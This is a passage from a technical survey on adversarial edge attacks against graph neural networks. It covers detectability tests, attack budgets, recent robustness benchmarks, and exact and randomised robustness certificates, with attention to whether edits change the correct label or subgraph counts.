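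Other studies use the *local clustering coefficient*, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves joined by an edge. For a node with degree $d_i$ in $t_i$ triangles, it is

$$c_i=\frac{2t_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}.$$

This is not equivalent to counting triangles. A node with three neighbours that belongs to one triangle has a coefficient of 1/3. If an attacker connects it to a node with which it has no common neighbours, its coefficient falls to 1/6 but the number of triangles stays the same. The coefficients of individual nodes can also change while their overall distribution stays almost the same.

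The *Structack* (2021) attack adds edges of this kind, between nodes with few connections and little in common. Because the attack is expected to change the clustering coefficients considerably, the paper proposes two tests, which check whether the degrees and the clustering coefficients still appear to come from the same distributions as before. An attack is considered unnoticeable if it passes both tests.

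### Would a defender notice?

The statistical tests compare the original graph with the edited one, which makes sense only for a defender who has kept summary figures, such as last month's degree distribution, but not the graph itself. A defender who still had the original graph could compare the two edge by edge and find every flip.

Even as models of such a defender, the tests are weak. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined four of them: Nettack's test, another test on degrees, one on clustering coefficients and one on homophily. They built an attack that adapts to each test:

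1. An ordinary attack proposes four times as many new edges as the budget allows.
2. The program adds these edges to the graph one at a time, always choosing the one that keeps the test score lowest.
3. It stops when it has used up the budget.

On Cora, choosing edges this way reduced the scores by 64% to 100% compared with the ordinary attack. The attack's effect on accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and for two of the tests it grew. The scores stayed near zero until the added edges reached 5% to 12% of the original number. None of the tests reached statistical significance before the added edges reached 10%, which is more than 500 edges.

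Jo and colleagues then trained a model to score how suspicious each edge is, using only the attacked graph's features and structure. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen attack edge as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original edge, where guessing would give 50%. The model did so 87% of the time on Cora, against a gradient-based attack that added 10% more edges. Simple models based only on degrees, clustering or homophily did so between 63% and 74% of the time. Many edits that pass the older tests can therefore be detected.

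Their paper lists the block-model experiments of Gosch and colleagues as another way of measuring noticeability, but those experiments measure whether an edit changes the most likely class. Adding a hundred links between papers on the same topic is easy to detect but leaves the correct label unchanged, while the four-flip swap changes the most likely class and is impossible to detect from the structure.

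Other restrictions limit which nodes the attacker can change. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, limit the number of nodes an attacker can manipulate and exclude nodes with many neighbours, reasoning that someone with a few bot accounts cannot edit a celebrity's account. In their experiments the attacker changes node features instead of edges, but the same limits could apply to edges.

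For each kind of rule, the table lists what the rule could reasonably model and an edit that satisfies the rule but can still change a node's most likely class.

| Rule | What it could model | An edit it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of flips | an attacker for whom every flip costs the same | replacing all the links of a paper that has only two |
| Same degree distribution | a defender who tracks degrees | a swap between edges from two different classes |
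| Same degree assortativity | a defender who tracks which degrees link to each other | the same swap, if the degrees match |
| Similar clustering coefficients | a defender who tracks clustering | a swap between two papers with one link each |
| Similar homophily | a defender who looks for links between dissimilar nodes | links to papers with similar texts but other topics |
| Access to a few minor nodes | an attacker with a few ordinary accounts | replacing the links of one of those accounts |

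### What a budget allows

Almost every study limits the number of flips, whatever else it requires. On Cora, which has 5,278 edges, the common global budget of 5% allows 263 flips, which is a lot for a network of only 2,708 papers with about four links each. An attacker who only deletes edges can isolate about 65 typical papers. One who only adds edges can give a misleading neighbour to 526 papers, or 19% of the network, because each new edge affects two papers.

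The same percentage can also mean different numbers of flips. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) lists Cora with 10,556 edges, exactly twice 5,278. Datasets often store each undirected edge once in each direction, so counting the stored entries doubles the number of edges. A 5% budget based on the doubled count would allow 527 flips.

Rewiring also causes confusion, because each rewiring uses two flips. ReWatt's budget of 3% of the edges therefore allows flips equal to 6% of the edges. When Ma and colleagues compared ReWatt with an earlier attack, they accounted for this by allowing the earlier attack two flips for every rewiring. Gao and colleagues did the same for Blackknife.

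Local budgets often depend on the target's degree. Nettack's standard budget is the degree plus two, on the grounds that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. For a paper with three links, this allows five flips, enough to delete all three links and add two misleading ones. In the block model, this budget could change the most likely class of almost every node when the features were weak.

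The effect of a fixed budget depends on how many neighbours a node has. One flip can remove a node's only link, but it changes just 1% of the links of a node with 100 neighbours. Nettack's budget grows with the number of neighbours, so the attacker gets 102 flips for the larger node. With this budget, the attack works on almost all nodes. On Cora, the model's accuracy was 0.3% for targets with up to five neighbours and 5% for those with 100 or more.

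Small changes to an attack's budget can also change the results a lot. Blackknife's success rate against the model mentioned above was 33% with one rewiring, 69% with two and 84% with three. With a larger budget, more of these successes may involve a neighbourhood that no longer supports the old label, but the success rate alone cannot show how many.

### Recent benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare many attacks and models under common rules, but their protocols do not include rechecking labels or recounting subgraphs after an attack. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six datasets. They limit perturbations only by a budget, with no constraint on degrees or other statistics, and count an attack as successful if it changes a correct prediction for a target node.

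Ngo and colleagues found that the choice of targets strongly affects the results. Most earlier studies followed Nettack and picked 40 nodes: the ten that the model classified most confidently, the ten it classified least confidently and twenty random ones. Because most nodes have few neighbours, such a sample contains few well-connected nodes, and attacks look more successful than they would on a broader sample. The team therefore added the ten nodes with the highest degrees and the ten with the lowest, and reduced the random ones to ten.

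Attack success depends on the model as much as on the targets. On Cora, the six attacks that fooled an ordinary GCN on more than a quarter of the targets with one flip succeeded on only 7% to 8% against GNNGuard, a defence that reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes. The crude baseline succeeded on 6%. As with label propagation, whether this behaviour is desirable depends on whether the new edges disguise the node or reflect a real change in it.

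Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, use much larger budgets. In their main experiments, the attacks change 20% of the edges at test time or 30% before training. The benchmark covers ten datasets in which every node has text attached, and compares graph neural networks with language models that also receive information about a node's neighbours.

They chose these budgets because weak attacks barely separate the models, so the ranking mostly reflects accuracy before the attack. This makes sense for comparing defences, but it doesn't address whether the labels stay correct. In a graph the size of Cora, a 20% budget allows 1,055 edge flips. If every flip adds an edge, 78% of the nodes can gain a new neighbour, and with a 30% budget every node can.

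The benchmark also includes text attacks, in which a language model rewrites the texts of 40% of the test nodes at test time so that their content differs from the original. If a paper's new text describes a different topic, its old label is hard to defend as correct, but the evaluation still uses it.

Simple graph neural networks withstood these text attacks well, while some language-model methods that had resisted edge attacks lost much of their accuracy. Lei and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Part of this trade-off arises because a model that gives little weight to a node's text will keep its prediction when the text changes, just as a model that ignores edges will when edges are flipped. Scoring against the old labels counts both as robust, whether or not the changed text or edges should have changed the answer.

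Their protocol does avoid one misleading kind of robustness. If the training graph includes the test nodes, a model could memorise its predictions for them and repeat these after any edit, so it would look perfectly robust to test-time attacks. Following a recommendation by Gosch and colleagues, the benchmark uses test-time attacks only on nodes absent from the training graph. Ngo and colleagues, by contrast, include the test nodes in the training graph even for test-time attacks.

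Community detection divides a graph into groups with many edges inside each group and few between groups, so the edges define the answer more directly. Goel and colleagues tested six graph neural networks while removing edges from 10% to 70% of the nodes. They kept only graphs that stayed connected, and measured how similar each model's groups were before and after the removal.

Deleting edges can destroy a graph's communities even if the graph stays connected. If most of the edges inside a group are gone, there is little reason to treat its members as a group, and a model that then divides the graph differently may be right. The experiments also showed smaller losses when the original communities were well defined. This could mean that the models recognise clear communities more reliably, or that clear communities are more likely to survive the deletions. On the synthetic graphs, checking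 how well the planted groups still fit the remaining edges could distinguish the two explanations.

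## What proofs of robustness cover

A certificate proves that a model's prediction stays the same for every graph in a perturbation space, which a failed attack cannot prove. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) explains that the guarantee applies to one threat model. If the space contains edits that change the correct label, the guaranteed prediction is wrong on some of the edited graphs, as with the planted houses.

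The five-node graph used earlier has one triangle, and a single flip can turn it into any of ten other graphs. Suppose a model outputs 1 for all eleven graphs. Its prediction is certifiably robust for a budget of one flip, but it is wrong for six of the graphs, because only five have exactly one triangle. A model that counted perfectly could not get this certificate, because its output would change with the count.

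### Bounding the error of a count

For counting, it is more useful to prove a bound on the model's error:

$$\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal{P}(G)}|f(\tilde G)-\mathcal{C}(\tilde G)|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{C}(\tilde G)$ is the correct count after the edit. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, rounding the output gives the correct count for every graph in the space, including those whose count has changed. The attack by Campi and colleagues searches for the same maximum error. Each edited graph it finds gives a lower bound on that error, while a certificate would give an upper bound.

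The proof has to compare each output with the count for the same graph, because bounding the two separately is not enough. One flip can leave the five-node graph with zero, one or two triangles. If we know only that the output also lies between zero and two, we cannot rule out an error of two, even if the model is always exact. A narrower output range doesn't solve this, because even a constant output of 1 is sometimes off by one.

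### How exact verifiers work

An exact verifier either proves that a prediction is robust or finds an edit that changes it. GNNev, by Liu and colleagues, turns this into a problem for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program:

1. Each edge on the list of fragile edges gets a variable, which is 1 if the attacker flips the edge and 0 if not. The sum of these variables can be at most $\Delta$, and local budgets limit the sum around each node.
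2. Each number the network computes also gets a variable, and constraints link it to the edge variables. For example, if the attacker deletes an edge, the message along it becomes zero.
3. A final constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the original prediction.
4. Gurobi looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution describes a successful attack. If there is no solution, the prediction is robust.

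To save time, GNNev first calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. It then gives Gurobi only the last layer and lets the inputs to that layer vary within their limits. If this looser problem has no solution, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and tries again.

Roblight, which Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) introduced in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, treats the fragile edges as unknown and runs two quick tests instead of using a general-purpose solver. The first test sets every unknown edge to its original state and checks whether the prediction has changed. The second calculates a range of possible scores for each class. If the original class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest, the prediction is robust for all the graphs being considered.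 If neither test gives an answer, Roblight picks an unknown edge and examines the graphs with and without it separately.

In the worst case, each additional fragile edge doubles the number of tests, but the quick tests usually rule out most possibilities. In one experiment on Cora, the number of tests was typically around $2^{0.29(|F|+1)}$, where $|F|$ is the number of fragile edges. For 30 fragile edges, this is about 500 tests, compared with two billion in the worst case.

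Exact verification will probably always be slow in some cases. Lu and colleagues prove that it is at least as hard as showing that no selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. We can build a graph in which one node has four neighbours, with features 3, 5, 8 and −11, and a network whose prediction depends on whether the neighbours' features add up to zero. The attacker may delete up to three edges. Deleting the edge to the 5 leaves 3 + 8 − 11 = 0 and changes the prediction. Certifying such a node means ruling out every selection, and no known method does this quickly for all long lists.

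### How much they can verify

Lu and colleagues compared the two tools on Cora, using four-layer networks. The attacker could delete 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, and each of the 2,708 papers was one task for each of these numbers, for a total of 10,832 tasks. Each task had a five-minute time limit, and the average times include only solved tasks.

| How a node combines its messages | Solved by Roblight | Average time | Solved by GNNev | Average time |
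|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23 s |
| maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 94 s |
| mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24 s |

Roblight can also find the largest number of deletions that a prediction withstands. For the network that adds up messages, one deletion was enough to change the prediction for 580 papers, while no set of deletions changed it for 1,447 others. Those 1,447 include any paper with no incoming edges, because messages in these networks travel only along the direction of an edge, so deletions cannot affect such a paper.

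These proofs are exact, but they cover only the edges on the fragile list. When Liu and colleagues tested additions on Cora, they listed one missing edge for each paper in the dataset, chosen at random from about 2,700 possible ones. A prediction that passes this test could still change if the attacker added an edge that wasn't on the list.

Verifying whole graphs is harder, because every node affects the result. On ENZYMES, a collection of protein graphs with 33 nodes on average, Roblight allowed the attacker to add or delete any edge, with budgets of up to five changes. For the network that adds up messages, it solved 3,556 of 3,600 tasks, in 3.7 seconds on average. It found only 160 of them robust.

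MUTAG is a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. If an edited graph does not describe a possible molecule, it has no correct label, so neither the old prediction nor the new one is right. Liu and colleagues note that adding or deleting an edge can easily produce an invalid structure, but they still count a changed prediction as a failure. They report 12.7% false positives after a single edge flip for networks that average their messages.

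### Certificates based on random edits

*Randomised smoothing* needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any model, whereas exact verifiers have to encode every step of a network. It makes many randomly edited copies of the input graph, classifies each copy and predicts the most common class. Two graphs that differ by a few flips produce similar collections of copies, so their vote shares can differ only by a limited amount. If the winning class has a large enough lead, it also wins for every graph within the budget. The vote shares come from samples, so this guarantee holds only with high probability.

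*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) uses different probabilities for adding and deleting edges, and certifies robustness to a separate number of each. In an experiment on MUTAG, the random edits deleted each edge with probability 0.4 and added each missing edge with probability 0.2.

These settings would not suit a task whose answer depends on exact structure. A triangle survives only if all three of its edges do, which happens in $0.6^3$ or about 22% of copies. If a graph has one triangle, most copies would therefore lack that triangle. Even with a perfect counter, the vote would reflect the counts in the edited copies rather than the count in the original.

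Osselin, Kenlay and Dong (2023), in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, reduce this problem by dividing the pairs of nodes into regions, each with its own flip probability. Their certificate then guarantees robustness to a separate number of flips in each region. In their synthetic task, each graph is a ten-node pattern joined by one edge to a random ten-node graph. The pattern is a ring in one class and a complete graph in the other. They use a low flip probability in the pattern, where edges determine the class, and a higher one in the random part.

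Turning the ring into the complete graph takes 35 flips. The stated rule doesn't assign a class to the graphs in between, such as a ring with one chord, so a certificate that allows even one flip in the pattern covers graphs that have no defined label. Setting the pattern's budget to zero avoids this.

A budget of zero around a pattern also doesn't keep the number of copies in the whole graph constant. Suppose we protect the three edges of the triangle in the five-node graph and allow one flip among the other seven pairs of nodes. Three of those seven flips create a second triangle, so the correct count can change even though the original triangle is safe.

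### Certificates for training-time attacks

Voting can also protect a model against changes to its training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* divides the edges, the known labels or both into groups and trains a separate model on each group. The models then vote on each node. As in XGNNCert, each label change or edge flip affects at most one vote.

The budgets limit only how many labels are changed and how many edges are flipped, with no condition on subgraphs or on the correct answers. This is reasonable for label changes, since mislabelling one paper in the training data doesn't change the topic of another. But edge flips can change which class is most likely for a node.

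Using more groups allows larger certificates but leaves each model less data to learn from. With 80 groups, the vote can withstand at most 40 changes. When the researchers split the labels of Cora-ML into 80 groups, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model. When they split the edges into more than 50 groups, almost no connections remained within each group. The models then performed like a network that ignores edges, which edge flips cannot affect. A large certificate can therefore mean that a model hardly uses the graph. To avoid this, the method adds predicted labels and predicted edges to each group before training.

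Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) allow an even wider range of changes in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*. Their method, PGNNCert, covers any combination of changes to edges, nodes and node features in the training data, up to a limit on their total size. In the version that divides edges into groups, a new node with ten edges counts as ten changes.

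### Graphs that differ only in their numbering

Two graphs with the same structure can also be many flips apart. The five-node graph is a triangle with a tail of two edges, and it keeps that structure if we swap the numbers of nodes 1 and 5. But its edges change from 12, 13, 23, 34 and 45 to 14, 23, 25, 34 and 35. This removes three edges and adds three, so the two adjacency matrices are six flips apart.

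Schuchardt and colleagues define robustness in a way that accounts for this. They look for a distance between graphs that meets three conditions:

- Renumbering the nodes of either graph does not change the distance.
- The distance is never larger than the original one, here the number of flips.
- Among all distances that meet the first two conditions, it is the largest.

Only one distance meets all three. If $d(A,\tilde A)$ is the number of flips between two adjacency matrices and $P$ is a matrix that renumbers the nodes, it is

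$$\hat d(A,\tilde A)=\min_P\, d\big(A,\,P\tilde AP^{\top}\big).$$

Any distance that meets the first two conditions stays the same when $\tilde A$ is renumbered, and for each numbering it is at most the number of flips. It is therefore at most $\hat d$, the smallest number of flips over all numberings. The distance $\hat d$ is the *graph edit distance*, the smallest number of edges one has to add or delete to turn one graph into a copy of the other.

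The edit distance between the two numberings above is zero. Calculating edit distance is hard in general, since a graph with 30 nodes has more than $10^{32}$ possible numberings.

We don't have to calculate the edit distance to certify robustness, however. Many models, including standard message-passing networks, are *equivariant* to renumbering, meaning that each node keeps its prediction when we renumber the nodes. If a certificate for such a model covers all graphs within $\Delta$ flips, it therefore also covers every renumbering of those graphs. Together, these are exactly the graphs within edit distance $\Delta$. For example, a certificate for one flip on the five-node graph also covers the renumbered version six flips away.

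Extending a certificate to renumbered graphs requires the certified model to be equivariant, including any vote or random edits added to it. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that random edits preserve equivariance if their probabilities depend only on whether an edge exists. With fixed regions, one would have to renumber the regions along with the nodes. For voting schemes, it matters how the edges are grouped. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* groups edges by the features of their end nodes, so renumbering leaves the groups the same. PGNNCert groups them by node number, so renumbering can change the groups and possibly the vote. Its certificate therefore does not automatically cover renumbered graphs.

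When nodes have features, a renumbering must move the features with the nodes. The four-flip swap described earlier exchanged the links of a biology paper and a physics paper but left their texts in place. It is therefore not a renumbering, and an attack of this kind still has a positive edit distance.

### Giving edits different costs

Schuchardt and colleagues also let the user choose how much each kind of edit costs. If adding an edge costs $c^+$ and deleting one costs $c^-$, the condition is

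$$c^+\cdot(\text{edges added})+c^-\cdot(\text{edges deleted})\le\varepsilon .$$

If adding an edge has a cost of $c^+=3$, deleting one has a cost of $c^-=1$, and the total cost is limited to 6, the attacker can add two edges, delete six, or add one and delete three. Earlier non-random certificates could only set each cost to one or infinity, and an infinite cost excluded that kind of edit. Five of these methods have since been extended to other costs.

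In a test with randomised smoothing on Cora-ML, raising the cost of adding edges made many more predictions provably robust for the same cost limit, while raising the cost of deleting them had almost no effect. The paper reporting the test concludes that additions are much more effective at changing predictions. The choice of noise may have contributed to this difference, because the random edits deleted each existing edge with probability 0.8 but added each missing edge with probability 0.001.

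An edit's cost can represent how hard the edit is for an attacker, but it doesn't show whether the edit changes the answer. In the five-node graph, adding edge 14 creates a triangle and adding edge 15 does not, but both edits have the same cost.

Renumbering a graph's nodes preserves every subgraph count, so it never changes the correct answer to a counting task. Deleting one edge produces a different graph at edit distance one from the original, but that distance does not determine whether a particular count changes. For example, if a graph's only triangle includes edge 12 but not edge 45, deleting edge 45 leaves the triangle count at one, while deleting edge 12 reduces it to zero.

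### Adding a triangle constraint

The constraints of a verifier such as GNNev could also require the number of triangles to stay the same. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge after the attack and 0 if not. This follows directly from the flip variables: $a_{ij}$ equals the flip variable if the edge was missing, and one minus that variable if the edge existed. (GNNev treats edges as directed, so an undirected graph would need a constraint linking the two directions.)

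For each set of three nodes, we add a variable $t_{ijk}\ge0$ and four inequalities:

$$t_{ijk}\le a_{ij},\qquad t_{ijk}\le a_{ik},\qquad t_{ijk}\le a_{jk},\qquad t_{ijk}\ge a_{ij}+a_{ik}+a_{jk}-2 .$$

If any of the three edges is missing, one of the first three inequalities forces $t_{ijk}$ to be 0. If all three are present, the last one forces it to be 1. The variables therefore mark the triangles, and one equation fixes their number:

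$$\sum_{i<j<k}t_{ijk}=T(G).$$

A graph with 30 nodes has 4,060 sets of three nodes, so this adds 4,060 variables and 16,240 inequalities. For a graph the size of Cora, it would add more than three billion variables. However, the program can leave out any set whose three pairs are all fixed or in which one edge is always missing.

The same variables can provide the error bound for a counting model. We remove the equation that fixes the number of triangles and ask the solver for an edited graph with

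$$f(\tilde G)-\sum_{i<j<k}t_{ijk}\ge\tfrac12\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{i<j<k}t_{ijk}-f(\tilde G)\ge\tfrac12 .$$

If neither problem has a solution, rounding the model's output gives the right count for every graph within the budget. The attacker can change the number of triangles, and the proof compares the output for each changed graph with the new count for that graph.

Some restrictions on triangles need no new variables:

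- **One flip.** The fragile list can contain only pairs of nodes without common neighbours, since flipping any other pair changes the count.
- **Deletions only.** The list can contain only edges that belong to no triangle, since deletions never create triangles to replace the ones they destroy.
- **The same triangles.** We remove the edges of all existing triangles from the list. For every other set of three nodes, we then require $a_{ij}+a_{ik}+a_{jk}\le2$, so that no new triangle can form.

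GNNev and Roblight could already handle the first two cases with a suitable list. But neither tool has an option to fix a subgraph count while allowing several additions and deletions. The certificates of Osselin and colleagues and of Schuchardt and colleagues also lack this option, as do the two voting methods for training-time attacks. The reviews of earlier work in the GNNev and Roblight papers do not mention a verifier that has it.

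Roblight could probably support such a constraint without integer programming. Its search works for any property that a program can check on a finished graph, such as "the prediction has changed and the number of triangles has not". While some edges are unknown, the final number of triangles must be at least the number formed by the known edges and at most the number there would be if all unknown edges were present. If the required count lies outside that range, Roblight could discard every graph that could result from filling in the unknown edges.

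In node classification on a large graph, the constraint might exclude few attacks. An attacker who destroys a triangle near the target can create another far away, where it has no effect on the prediction. Creating the second triangle uses part of the budget. To account for this, the verifier would have to include distant edges, which GNNev currently leaves out because they cannot affect the target.

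A bigger obstacle for counting is that both verifiers handle only message-passing networks, which cannot count triangles in general. PPGN can, but it multiplies two tables that both depend on the edges. Its constraints would therefore contain products of unknown values, which are usually much harder for a solver than the sums in a message-passing network. Lu and colleagues also know of no exact results for message-passing networks with more than four layers or more than 32 numbers per node in each layer.
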